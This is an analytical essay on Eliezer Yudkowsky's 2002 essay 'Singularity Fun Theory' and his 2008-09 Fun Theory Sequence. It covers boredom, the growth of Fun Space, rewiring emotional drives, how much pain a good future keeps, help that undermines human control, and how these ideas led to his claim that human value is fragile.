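# Yudkowsky's "Singularity Fun Theory" (2002) and the Fun Theory Sequence (2009)

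## The 2002 essay on whether an endless life could stay fun

Fun theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make a very long or greatly improved life worth living. Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, introduced it in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a short essay arguing that people who live forever and can rebuild their own minds need not run out of things worth doing. He later marked the essay obsolete and referred readers to the Fun Theory Sequence, a series of blog posts from December 2008 and January 2009. He drew on the series when he argued that human value is fragile, a claim that writers on AI safety were still disputing in 2026.

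In January 2002 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Seven months earlier, in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had described how one might design a machine that benefits people and keeps doing so as it grows smarter. He defined the Singularity there as the point in history when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, and he thought present predictions break down beyond it. He was part of a community of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and many of them expected to live for a very long time.

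In 2002, people on a transhumanist mailing list were discussing what to do with an endless life. One correspondent asked what would be left once a civilization had put every atom to use. Another suggested inventing new art until it became uninteresting, then suspending oneself until one's protons decayed. Yudkowsky's whole answer, in *Re: Post Singularity Earth* (2002), was "You have fun", with a link to "Singularity Fun Theory".

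### The table-leg carver

The endless life that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid comes from *Permutation City*, a 1994 science-fiction novel by Greg Egan. In 2002 he referred to it in one line, asking whether people would have to remove their own capacity for boredom to enjoy a thousand years of carving table legs. He quoted the passage at length in *Complex Novelty*, a 2008 post. Egan's character Peer is a human mind running as software. He has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. His "exoself", a program that manages his mind from outside, imposes a new vocation on him at random intervals, and each one absorbs him completely while it lasts. Before woodwork he contributed new results to group theory. Before that he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and earlier still he spent sixty-seven years studying the human brain.

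Readers disagree about what has gone wrong with Peer. In *Attempting Immortality*, the literary scholar Farnell (2000) reads these "prosthetic interests" as a doomed attempt to fill a void, because in an infinite life Peer must eventually "come full circle" and repeat himself. A commenter under *Complex Novelty* thought instead that Peer had not used up the harder pursuits, and that the exoself had just happened to pick table legs next. If the commenter is right, the passage is poor evidence that an immortal would run out of challenges. It still raises the other half of the problem, whether satisfaction matters when a mind has simply adjusted itself to be satisfied.

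Yudkowsky described that kind of life with a word from Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. "Sphexishness" means blind, mechanical repetition, and Hofstadter took it from the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the well-known story, a wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects again, and she repeats this every time the experimenter moves the cricket. The real insect seems less rigid. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the observation back to 1879 and pointed to experiments in which wasps changed their behaviour after many repetitions. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the wasp. He used "sphexishness" to name what bores people and "antisphexishness" to name their tendency to be bored by it.

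A very powerful mind might seem more prone to such boredom than a human one. It could generalize so well that all problems looked the same, or examine its own workings and find only predictable steps. A million years would also be a long time for any mind to fill.

Yudkowsky looked for one activity that avoids all of this. He chose solving complex, novel problems that break down into subproblems, which break down further. He allowed that other kinds of fun may well exist, but argued that a single inexhaustible kind would be enough to answer the worry. He added the condition that the fun be "philosophically acceptable". This phrase is important to his argument, but he explained it only in a parenthesis. He meant that the mind must not owe its fun merely to an artificially stimulated sense of novelty, or to a sense of repetition that is switched off.

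### A mind that can see its own machinery

Yudkowsky imagines a person, Carol, who carries out by hand the steps of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape. The computation is a superintelligence having fun. Carol will soon be bored, because her whole attention goes to a repetitive task and she cannot see the larger patterns it produces. An "autopotent" mind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for one with total self-awareness and total power to modify itself, might seem to be in Carol's position with respect to its own thoughts.

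Yudkowsky gives two reasons why a mind that can inspect its own low-level operations need not be bored by them. First, bringing every elementary computation to conscious attention takes many further computations, so a mind would use complete self-inspection sparingly. It might instead have something like an extra sense that picks up only unusual events at the lowest level. Second, the mind can exempt its routine view of these operations from whatever mechanism makes it bored. People already live like this, since the visual cortex processes images without any boredom setting in. Ordinary boredom could still apply when the mind made an exception and gave a low-level event its full attention.

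Like Peer, the autopotent mind switches off part of its boredom, but only its boredom with the machinery underneath its life, and it still needs novelty in what it consciously does. Peer is so disturbing because he has stopped being bored by the activity that makes up his life. Yudkowsky declares the autopotent mind's exemption acceptable "in this case" without giving a rule for separating good cases from bad ones, but the distinction seems sound enough for his purpose.

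### The Rubik's Cube and the size of Fun Space

The fear about generalizing is harder to answer. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine someone of human intelligence who has never seen a Rubik's Cube or anything like it. Solving it means discovering some deep ideas. In *Complex Novelty* he named a few, including parity and the "operator", a sequence of moves that makes one limited change and leaves almost everything else in place. Once the solver has these ideas, a second scrambled cube may be relaxing, but most of the fun is gone. To recover it, the solver has to invent a new game, such as taking a cube that someone has scrambled with only a few turns and trying to reverse exactly those turns.

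A more intelligent solver gets through the fun faster. A person might see a four-dimensional version of the puzzle as a completely new problem, while a transhuman, a mind well beyond human ability, might see it as one it has already solved. Yudkowsky accepts this, but only "relative to a specific problem". Humans tire of tasks that would occupy an ape for years, but they are not worse off, because they have problems of their own that no ape could take up. He uses the term Fun Space for the activities that a given mind would find novel and challenging enough to be worth doing. Each step up in intelligence makes the old Fun Space trivial and opens a larger one.

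Yudkowsky writes that experience "seems to indicate" exponential growth in Fun Space for a linear increase in intelligence. Part of this is simple arithmetic. A problem specified in *n* binary digits can take 2ⁿ forms, so each additional digit doubles the number of problems that one can state. But a mind will understand only some of these problems, and many of those will be trivial or involve the same lesson as a problem it has already solved. The better the mind generalizes, the more problems a single lesson covers. So 2ⁿ is an upper limit on the size of Fun Space, and we can infer very little from it about how fast Fun Space grows.

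The rest of the case is a comparison between apes and humans, which cannot establish the conclusion. It supplies only two points, and a straight line fits two points as well as an exponential curve does. Yudkowsky also gives no unit for intelligence or fun, so it is unclear what a linear increase in either would be. He concedes that a demonstration would require a more mathematical theory than he had. Instead, he answers the opposite fear, that each further increment of fun requires exponentially more intelligence, by saying that this is contrary to the human species' experience so far. The reply has some force, since human brains are not astronomically larger than those of apes, yet people have far more to occupy them.

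Yudkowsky does not need growth to be exponential. It would be enough if every level of intelligence offered novelty for as long as a mind stayed there, and if there were always another level to move to. The second condition is demanding. A mind of fixed size can be in only a finite number of states, so it cannot keep encountering new things forever. Endless fun of this kind therefore requires endless growth, and he does not ask whether anything might stop that growth.

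### New objects for old drives

Yudkowsky raises the objection that purely abstract problems, even in unlimited supply, might not keep anyone interested for a million years. His answer begins with food. Evolution gave humans separate emotional drives suited to their ancestors' conditions. Fat, for example, tastes better than lettuce because it was more valuable fifty thousand years ago. Tastes, smells and textures combine into an enormous but finite number of possible meals, which a long enough life would exhaust. Eating has also lost its connection with achievement, since people no longer have to hunt or gather before they eat.

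New transhumanists often asked whether they would miss eating after uploading their minds to computers. Yudkowsky ranks the remedies by how "enlightened" they are. A simulated world in which one can eat a million bags of potato chips without gaining weight ranks low, and working through every possible good meal ranks only slightly higher. One could connect the food drive to a new, nonhuman sense, but if that sense were no more complex than taste, it would become boring just as quickly. The lowest-ranked remedy is switching on the pleasure centre directly, with no experience attached, which he calls "blissing out". The more usual word is wireheading, which *Creating Friendly AI* traces to a Larry Niven story about people who run electrodes into their pleasure centres.

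Yudkowsky proposes detaching the drives from food and sex and attaching them to novel problems. Wiring sexual pleasure to the Rubik's Cube would not be enough, because the Cube is probably less complex than sex and is a game for one player. An engineered drive should reward subtasks and their subtasks as well as the final solution, with tension and anticipation that rise as a subgoal comes nearer. Hunger similarly rewards tasting, chewing and swallowing, rather than giving a single reward later in proportion to the calories. To prevent repetition, Yudkowsky adds that the mind should never receive rewards for solving small problems drawn from a small, bounded set, because it could then settle into collecting those rewards over and over, as Peer does with table legs.

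Yudkowsky overstates his result here. He began by calling his account "a sufficient rather than a necessary definition" of fun, but now he proposes that emotional involvement in an ever-expanding space of new problems is "a necessary and sufficient condition" for inexhaustible, acceptable fun. If the condition is sufficient, at least one kind of endless life escapes boredom. If it is also necessary, every other kind fails, including a life of friendship or contemplation in which nobody solves anything new. He offers no argument for that stronger claim. He shows that food and direct stimulation do not qualify, but this does not rule out other candidates. Later he says only that the problem has "at least one humanly understandable solution". His argument should be judged by this weaker claim, which is all that a reply to the worry about boredom requires.

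### Altruism where nobody needs saving

This treatment does not work for some emotions, because they depend on the world being dangerous. If humanity makes itself safe, nobody will save the life of someone they love again. Yudkowsky does not find that alarming in itself, since many people today never save a spouse's life and do not feel their lives are worse for it. The harder case is a world where nobody can do anything for another person that the other could not do alone. He argues that altruism towards a loved one requires that the loved one greatly want something they cannot get without help.

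Multiplayer games could fill this gap. Yudkowsky's example is helping a loved one conquer a kingdom in EverQuest, an online fantasy game he admits he had never played. For the help to matter, the loved one must care enough that failure would make her really unhappy. Perhaps transhumans would keep a few unfulfilled desires and a limited amount of unhappiness. Or they might adjust their emotions so that providing a great benefit felt as satisfying as preventing a disaster. Yudkowsky also suggests a more complex arrangement, in which the loved one feels unhappy about the kingdom if and only if her exoself predicts that she will be able to conquer it someday, however far off.

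He calls this "managed unhappiness" and is clearly uneasy about it. Being attached to emotions that require suffering may be a poor reason to bring suffering into a world that could do without it. One might also doubt that unhappiness is real if the sufferer can turn it off. He answers that he would accept removing the feeling that only unavoidable troubles are real. He does not address a further difficulty. If the exoself predicts that she will win her kingdom with or without help, the helper only speeds things up, and it is no longer true that she could not succeed otherwise. For that condition to hold, the prediction would have to include the help.

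Yudkowsky sets limits on simulated adventures. Someone could enter a simulation of the television series *The X-Files* as Scully and rescue a Mulder who is merely controlled by the computer. If she first erased her memory of the outside world, it would be doubtful whether the frightened person inside had consented. If she kept her memory but rewired herself to be just as desperate to save him, that might cross from emotional engineering into self-delusion. Yudkowsky prefers games with real people. He would accept altruism becoming rare, so long as everyone had at least one chance at it, and would let the emotions that go with personal danger disappear along with the danger.

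### What the argument leaves open

One of Yudkowsky's own reservations is that the rewired drives remain arbitrary. A passion for ever-harder puzzles never becomes repetitive to the mind that has it, but from far enough outside there is no more reason for it than for a passion for fat. He answers that existing human drives are also arbitrary, as well as sphexish (mechanically repetitive), so the change would still be an improvement. A commenter under *Complex Novelty* could not see how solving the *n*th irrelevant mathematical problem was better than lathing the *n*th table leg. Variety answers a complaint about repetition, but the commenter was complaining about pointlessness. Yudkowsky says only that he does not think anyone can yet know whether arbitrariness can be overcome.

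He also allows that an objective morality would make the essay irrelevant, because fun might then have nothing to do with what matters. *Creating Friendly AI* explains that he means a set of purely factual statements that would persuade any intelligent mind to pursue a particular goal. He thought such a thing "probably nonexistent".

Yudkowsky assumes that some part of the human mind will last indefinitely, an assumption he calls "rather shaky." The solutions he proposes are all for minds that still dislike repetition and enjoy discovery. A mind without those traits would have no use for Fun Space. He raised this caveat only in passing in the optimistic 2002 essay, but seven years later he treated the possibility that other minds might lack boredom altogether as a reason for alarm.

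## The posts of 2008 and 2009 that replaced the essay

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He began the series with "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" on 17 December 2008 and wrote roughly two dozen posts in six weeks. According to the LessWrong topic page "Fun Theory", he published a guide to the series on 25 January 2009 and a condensed version, "31 Laws of Fun", the next day. LessWrong, a community site for the blog's readers, opened in March 2009, and the posts moved there.

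Yudkowsky was now writing for more than his fellow transhumanists. In the guide he complained that critics treat endless boredom as a decisive argument against life extension and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. He also wanted to answer believers who say that God permits evil for the sake of freedom or self-reliance. He argued that a benevolent designer could have built a world much better than ours even in those respects.

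Yudkowsky does not mention the 2002 essay in *31 Laws of Fun* or in the four posts where he departs from it most clearly: *Complex Novelty*, *Changing Emotions*, *Serious Stories* and *Free to Optimize*. The notice calling the essay obsolete doesn't identify the arguments he had rejected, so we have to compare the texts to find out what changed. On his website, he applied the same verdict to everything he had written in 2002 or earlier.

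### Morality without an outside source

One large change concerned morality. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a post from September 2008, Yudkowsky reconstructed an argument he had made in 1997. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility doesn't affect what we should do. We can therefore act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to agree on what it is, so they should build a superintelligence to find out. If there is no meaning, building the machine was no worse than doing anything else.

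By 2008 he thought this was wrong in more ways than he could count. He had treated utility as a substance that outcomes contain, with zero meaning that they were meaningless. But the argument works just as well if every outcome has a utility of 100, because only differences in utility can favour one choice over another. He had also assumed, without noticing, that a logic capable of compelling any mind would be the same as what humans mean by "right".

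He gave up the view gradually. In 2001 he already thought an objective morality probably did not exist, yet in the 2002 essay he still allowed that such a morality might make fun irrelevant. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admitted that he could no longer say in which year the important events had happened. By the time of the series he held that human values have no source outside humans. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page concludes from this that people have no basis for a value system except the one they already have. On this view, no later discovery could correct a badly designed future, so a description of what people value has to be reasonably complete, and altering the minds that hold those values becomes risky.

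### Novelty without exponential growth

In *Complex Novelty* Yudkowsky is more careful about the size of Fun Space than he was in 2002. He argues that learning is fun but "uses up fun", because nobody can have the same stroke of genius twice. Only problems in the borderland between triviality and impossibility are worth a mind's time. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy, while others that used to be impossible become possible. Someone who has solved a Rubik's Cube, for instance, will find it easier to invent group theory.

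Yudkowsky still thinks that Fun Space grows faster than brain size, but he no longer says that it grows exponentially. The number of problems a mind of size N can represent grows as 2ᴺ, but he argues that fun could grow at "some ridiculously tiny rate" such as N² and still provide more than anyone could use up before moving to a higher level of intelligence. At N = 100, N² is 10,000, while 2ᴺ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰.

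Ten thousand problems would not fill a very long life, so the argument depends on N being large. Yudkowsky doesn't define N, but we can take it as the number of bits available to a mind. A mind with a billion bits, about 125 megabytes, would then have 10¹⁸ problems to solve, which would last about 32 billion years at one per second. The N² claim is more cautious and more plausible than the one he made in 2002. But he still gives no reason why the true rate should be at least N², and a sufficiently good generalizer might learn the same few lessons from most of the 10¹⁸ problems.

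He considers that possibility himself. If there were only so many ideas as deep as parity, and a long-lived mind learned them all, mathematics would have nothing left to offer it except facts like 845 × 109 = 92,105. His reply uses the Busy Beaver function, BB(N), which is the most steps that a Turing machine with N states can take on an initially blank tape and still halt. No program can compute BB(N) for every N, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given machine will ever stop. One could run an N-state machine for BB(N) steps, and if it had not stopped by then, it never would. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve the halting problem.

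No finite rule can therefore generate all the record-holding machines, because such a rule would give a program for computing BB. Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that successive record-holders keep behaving in new and interesting ways. With infinite time, a mind could run all the machines and would eventually find the record-holder for every N, though it could never be certain it had done so. He describes the result as something like "an infinite sequence of learnable deep insights".

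Yudkowsky calls the argument only suggestive. The waiting times are unimaginably long, and nobody could run the search in a universe with limited resources. The mathematics also shows only that no rule covers all the champions, and a machine's behaviour can be impossible to summarise without teaching anyone anything deep. He anticipates the objection that spending eternity on the odd behaviour of slightly larger Turing machines would not be exciting, and answers that novelty is only one dimension of fun.

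By 2008 mathematicians had proved the first four values of the Busy Beaver function, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Yudkowsky gave the fifth as "believed to be" 47,176,870. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers, confirmed this value with a computer-checked proof. For the sixth value he quoted a lower bound of about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹. By mid-2025 a contributor known as mxdys had raised that bound above a tower of exponents made of ten million 10s.

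The proof of the fifth value modestly supports his hint. The collaborators had to decide whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General methods settled all but about a dozen, which needed individual proofs. So almost every machine was another familiar case, but a few required new ideas.

Soenke Ziesche and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took up Fun Space in *Artificial Fun* (2016). They defined it as the space of potential activities that are not boring, and asked which parts of it different types of minds could reach. They considered the much larger range of possible minds, whereas Yudkowsky had mostly compared apes, humans and enhanced humans.

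### Whether a puzzle is better than a table leg

Several readers of *Complex Novelty* thought that an unlimited supply of puzzles missed the point. One imagined a future in which people can copy an insight from one brain to another. Only an idea new to everyone would then be a real discovery, and anyone who learned a known idea the slow way would be pretending that the fast way did not exist. The same reader saw no advantage in solving an invented problem over making another table leg, and doubted that the universe held enough natural problems. Another asked what use solving BB(254) would be. A third suggested that a mind might come to see all problems as members of one class, "problems", and lose interest in all of them.

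The most direct exchange began when the commenter ShardPhoenix asked how fun would differ from wireheading once there was nothing left in the outside world to improve. Someone whom another commenter took to be Yudkowsky replied that people searching for something external to affect must eventually run out of universe, and that those who find no joy in what is internal will lead empty lives.

The reply is right that the demand for an external purpose has to stop somewhere. But it doesn't distinguish the puzzle from the table leg, because Peer, Egan's contented carver, also takes joy in something merely internal. Someone in the thread promptly asked what could be more internal than wireheading. The better answer that followed was that wireheading is bad because it lacks challenge, novelty, emotion and other people, not because it is internal. On this view, the value of a life doesn't lie in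 any single feature.

### From one kind of fun to thirty-one laws

In 2002 Yudkowsky needed only one inexhaustible kind of fun. By January 2009 novelty was just one of his many requirements. He thought people should use their senses and bodies as well as their brains, and that their lives should keep improving in ways they can look forward to but not fully predict. They should make things with tools they understand, and live in communities small enough that they can be good at something and have some say in what happens. They should also deal with other people, whose minds are among the most complicated things they will ever meet.

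He supports these laws with visions of the future that satisfy one wish and neglect the rest. In *High Challenge* he imagines programmers making a video game steadily easier, so that players collect more gold per hour, until the players only stare at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". He proposes removing low-quality drudgery to make room for better challenges, rather than removing work itself. He also advises authors to picture a typical day for someone who has lived in the new world for a while. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear "You'll never have to work again", but might not be having much fun two months later.

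The essay relied on ever more complex multiplayer games to keep people emotionally involved, but one law in *31 Laws of Fun* counts against that solution. Yudkowsky writes there that life should not consist of disconnected episodes, and that one great video game after another "does not make a life story". A commenter objected that players can learn from virtual experiences, discuss them and carry things over from one to the next. The objection seems correct, and it suggests that the problem is a lack of lasting consequences, which a well-designed game could provide.

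Yudkowsky is more cautious here, as he no longer expects one ingredient to be enough. His project is also more ambitious, because he has moved from showing that eternal life need not be boring to describing a life that people would want. He leaves "the simultaneous solution of all these design requirements" to the reader, and it isn't obvious that one exists. For example, he wants people to grow steadily more intelligent but also wants to alter minds as little as possible. If some people grew faster than others, they might also become the overwhelming superiors that he wants to keep out of ordinary people's lives.

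### Surroundings before minds

The essay's main proposal was to redirect the drives for food and sex toward novel problems. Seven years later, Yudkowsky advised changing the environment before considering changes to minds, and then preferring small mental changes to large ones.

He gives his reasons in *Changing Emotions*, using the example of a man who wants to become a female version of himself. A new body alone would require remapping the parts of the brain that handle sensation and movement. A judo expert would have to relearn judo, or have his skills adjusted for him. None of this would alter his attractions or his habits of thought. Yudkowsky thinks rewriting the whole brain at once would produce a different person. A gradual rewrite would require every intermediate stage to work as a mind, although evolution never tested any of them. The new circuits might also be unable to read memories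 that the old ones recorded. He ends up imagining a brain that can run in both modes, which is more complicated than any human brain.

A trans woman who commented on the post objected that he had assumed gendered behaviour is wired into the brain from birth. She thought anyone claiming a biological cause should have to show it for each behaviour. If she is right, his example is much less extreme than he supposed. His general point still holds, since rebuilding a working mind is hard however much men and women differ. He allows that a wholly new emotion might be easier to add, but nobody would have tested the resulting mind beforehand, and a person who made the wrong change would not want to change back.

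This is the clearest case of increased caution, but Yudkowsky does not rule out emotional change. He doubts that anyone will still want chocolate-chip cookies "when the last sun grows cold". In 2002 he called some changes "philosophically acceptable" without explaining how to recognize them. He ends the 2009 post by asking what distinguishes good emotional changes from bad ones, but does not answer.

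### How much pain to keep

Yudkowsky had suggested "managed unhappiness" in 2002 so that people could still do something important for those they loved. In *Serious Stories* he asks more broadly whether a good future should contain pain at all. He considers the argument that every good life must include a little pain, because a world without pain or sorrow contains no stories worth reading, and nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about.

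He is not convinced, because the best story and the best life meet different standards. People can go for years without a disaster and be content. He also suspects that tragedies dominate great literature because human brains now feel pain more intensely than pleasure. A novice can cause terrible pain in seconds, while even an expert needs hours to produce a comparable pleasure, if they can do it at all. If engineers corrected that imbalance, happiness might make equally powerful stories.

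The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish all suffering. Yudkowsky thinks this is very probably feasible, but he prefers a "path of courage" that would remove the kind of pain that destroys people and make people stronger, leaving a world with "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". He offers little argument for stopping there. He worries that deleting large parts of human nature might reduce it to something much simpler, but he admits that he may only be afraid of a very different world, and he ends the discussion undecided.

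In the posts, Yudkowsky keeps more pain than the small, adjustable unhappiness of the essay, and for a different reason, since altruism no longer depends on it. In the laws drawn from his post "Higher Purpose", he accepts that a good world will run low on victims to rescue, and says that people there can care about friends, truth, freedom and common projects. This solves the essay's problem more simply than making someone unhappy about a kingdom in EverQuest. He is more cautious about deleting pain than he was in 2002, and less sure of his answer.

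### Help that takes over

In the essay, powerful machines were mostly conveniences, but in *Free to Optimize* Yudkowsky treats even well-meaning powerful helpers as a danger to people's control of their own lives. Someone who knows that help will always come may stop trying. Help can also be so effective that a person's choices no longer affect the outcome.

He illustrates the loss of control with money. An AI that guarantees you at least $1,000,000 predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You earned 99.975 per cent of the total yourself, but your work made no difference to how much you ended up with, because if you had earned nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the full million. The same is true of any earnings up to $1,000,000. If the AI instead gives you a million regardless of what you earn, it helps you far more, yet everything you earn adds to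 your total.

Yudkowsky then adds that if the AI made the same million-dollar gift because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, you would lose control again. It seems strange that the value of your work should depend on a machine's private reasoning. A commenter offered a neater account, in which your control depends on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. This keeps Yudkowsky's conclusion but explains the difference through the AI's behaviour, which makes it easier to understand.

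His remedy is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to use for their own ends. People build aeroplanes by learning how gravity works, not by praying to it. He compares this with courts that follow precedent so that people can plan around the law, though he adds that modern law has become too complicated for this to work well. One reader replied that the rules of a much better world might be so complex that applying them would take an intelligence, which would bring back the meddling helper. Yudkowsky had presented stable rules only as a minimum that any other solution should match.

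"Amputation of Destiny" discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines run a human civilization. The post adds that people can suffer merely from being overshadowed, a worry with no counterpart in the essay. *31 Laws of Fun* gives two solutions. Either people's emotions change so that they don't mind being unnecessary, or the superior minds stay well away from human affairs.

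### Stories about a good future

Yudkowsky had argued in a section of *Singularity Fun Theory* headed "Sorry, you still can't write a post-Singularity story" that present-day readers have emotions adapted to a hostile universe, so a better world might be exciting for its inhabitants and still make no emotional sense to us. In *Serious Stories* he recalls believing that a good Singularity would be the end of all stories, when he imagined AI as a safe genie that granted individual wishes. He later decided he should have taken this as a warning, because if he could not think of a single story he would want to read about that future, perhaps he would not want to live in it.

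He became bolder on this point and addressed *31 Laws of Fun* to authors who want to try. He tells them to imagine a world that would shock them at first, as ours would shock Benjamin Franklin, and to avoid one that merely confirms their politics. He says their characters need something to care about that is less dreadful than an invading Dark Lord, and can always make life difficult for one another. He also advises authors to learn to write in an easier setting first.

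However, he keeps part of the old restriction. He tells authors to avoid futures whose characters feel no pain or have learned not to mind being unnecessary, even if those futures might be good to live in, because human readers cannot follow such characters.

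## How boredom led to the claim that value is fragile, January 2009

In 2002 Yudkowsky treated boredom mainly as a setting that a mind's designer could adjust, and he worried that a powerful mind might get bored too easily. On 18 January 2009, a month into the Fun Theory series, he posted *In Praise of Boredom*, which considered a powerful mind that never gets bored. He named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, though he admitted that such a short list was "a fool's errand". If any one of them were missing, he wrote, the future would lose most of its expected value. Eleven days later, in *Value is Fragile*, he turned this remark into a general claim about human values.

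### What ought to be boring

Human boredom is selective. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing or with obeying the same laws of physics every day. But playing one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time ought to be boring, even if a few pixels changed colour on each attempt. Yudkowsky had already suggested in *Complex Novelty* that an activity becomes boring when it stops providing new insights. Breathing doesn't provide any either, so he needed to allow some exceptions.

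Yudkowsky allows two exceptions to boredom. The first is for processes so basic, or with so few possible variations, that a mind must repeat them to do anything else, such as cell division or the switching of transistors. The second is for things that are bound up with a person's identity or values, and so general that they leave room for an immense range of activities even if they never change. Thinking is one of these. He imagines someone who is discovering the true laws of physics, gets bored with changing beliefs in response to evidence, and decides to believe anything people write on the message board 4chan. He concludes that a mind should look for novelty at the levels in between.

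Yudkowsky keeps the 2002 exemption for low-level processes and the fear behind it. His new example is a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it can watch its own code and sees the same few routines running over and over. He admits to "a small unreasonable fear" that understanding the algorithms of intelligence would end his own enjoyment in the same way. He doesn't expect this, since he already knows roughly how learning works and still enjoys learning.

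The essay had no rule for deciding which exemptions from boredom are acceptable and which are like the one that keeps Peer, Egan's software character, happily carving table legs. Yudkowsky now has a rule that a mind should get bored at the middle levels, which include carving table legs. The rule is only approximate because, as one commenter pointed out, people also value constancy in some middle-level matters, such as sexual fidelity. Another commenter, Emile, thought a single exemption would be enough, because people don't get bored with things they do unconsciously or only as a means to something else, like jumping in a Mario game. This is simpler, but a factory job is a means to a wage and can still be very boring. Yudkowsky was also asking how boredom should work in the long run, not how the brain produces it.

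### Why the need to explore does not produce boredom

Yudkowsky calls the desire for a "steady trickle" of novelty a terminal value, which means that people want novelty for its own sake. Evolution may have given humans boredom because it made them explore, but people now explore even when they gain nothing else by it. Every agent has to divide its time between exploration (trying options that could turn out better) and exploitation (using the best option it has found). Yudkowsky warns against inferring from this that any rational agent would end up with something like boredom, because boredom is only one way of exploring and not the most efficient.

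An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a known activity gives an agent 10 units an hour of whatever it values. An untried activity has a 1 per cent chance of giving 12 and otherwise gives 5, and the agent needs one hour to find out which. The trial hour gives 0.01 × 12 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.07 units on average, 4.93 fewer than the known activity. If the untried activity gives 12, the agent gains 2 units in every later hour, so the trial adds an average of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 units for each hour that remains. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if more than 4.93 ÷ 0.02, or about 247, hours remain.

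An agent with a million hours left and plenty of untried activities like this one would begin by exploring. It would need 100 trials on average to find an activity worth 12, which is 0.01 per cent of its time. If it knows that no activity is worth more, it will then repeat that one for the rest of its time. A person would grow tired of it and might switch to something new worth 11. The agent explores because it is uncertain, so it stops once it has nothing useful left to learn. Human boredom reduces the value of the repeated activity, so a person would get bored even if they had known from the start what every activity was worth.

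Yudkowsky makes the same point with a paperclip maximizer, an imagined powerful agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would devote a lot of resources to researching better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As the research yielded less and less, it would shift its resources to production, always using the best method it had found. Its plans might be very complicated, but it would have no reason to seek variety for its own sake.

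He also imagines alien species whose boredom differs from ours. One might spend its whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game, perhaps leaving unconscious machines to search for a better one. A species that got bored more easily than humans would abandon games before it became good at them, and its civilization would look chaotic to us. But if the aliens shared our preference for learning new things, we and they might find each other's civilizations worth visiting.

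### Three minds with one value missing

In *Value is Fragile* Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". By metamorals he means the standards by which people judge and revise their own morals, so inheriting them leaves room for a great deal of change. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings who pursue experiences he cannot imagine and aims he could never understand, but he thinks it would not come about without any inheritance from human values. He expects something dull instead, and his usual example is a universe tiled with paperclips.

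Yudkowsky supports the thesis by imagining three minds, each with nearly all of human value. The first lacks boredom and replays "a single highly optimized experience" until the end of time. The second wants the feelings that humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, when it has done neither. He compares it to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device for giving people any experience they like. The third mind makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky is less sure about this case, because he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

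The cases differ slightly from the list he had given eleven days earlier. Boredom and consciousness remain, but the need for feelings to be about something real replaces sympathy. He never claims to have a complete list, so this is not a contradiction, but it shows that he was choosing examples by intuition rather than deriving them from a theory.

The cases also persuade only people who share his reactions to them. A commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason a civilization should not collapse into "orgasmium", matter arranged to experience nothing but intense pleasure, once it had met its other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Someone who agrees will not think a future without boredom has lost much. Yudkowsky could reply that few people would choose such a future. That is probably true, but it is a claim about human preferences, and he cites no evidence for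 it.

### Complexity without fragility

Yudkowsky writes that "Value isn't just complicated, it's fragile", and these are separate claims. To see why, imagine two ways of measuring how good a future is. Both use the same ten components, *v*₁ to *v*₁₀, each of which can range from 0 to 1:

| | All ten components at 1 | One component at 0 | Value that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*₁₀ | 10 | 9 | 90% |
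| Product: *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*₁₀ | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The two measures are equally complex, but only the product is fragile. So human value could have many parts without the loss of one ruining the future. Yudkowsky needs the three imagined minds to show that at least some parts of human value behave more like factors in a product than terms in a sum.

"Not every single blow will shatter all value", Yudkowsky writes, but more than one possible blow would. A formula that mixes multiplication and addition fits this better, such as *v*₁ × *v*₂ × *v*₃ × (*v*₄ + … + *v*₁₀). With every component at 1, the total is 7. Setting *v*₁ to zero makes the total 0, while setting *v*₁₀ to zero leaves 6.

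His cases each leave out a value entirely, so they are much weaker evidence about small mistakes. If all ten components fell by 10 per cent, the sum would also fall by 10 per cent, while the product would fall to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent of its former value. That is a serious loss, but far from "almost nothing of worth". The cases therefore don't fully support the word "detailed" in his thesis. A later post, *On the fragility of values*, argues that values are fragile while people are still trying to define them, but reasonably robust once fully specified in a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome.

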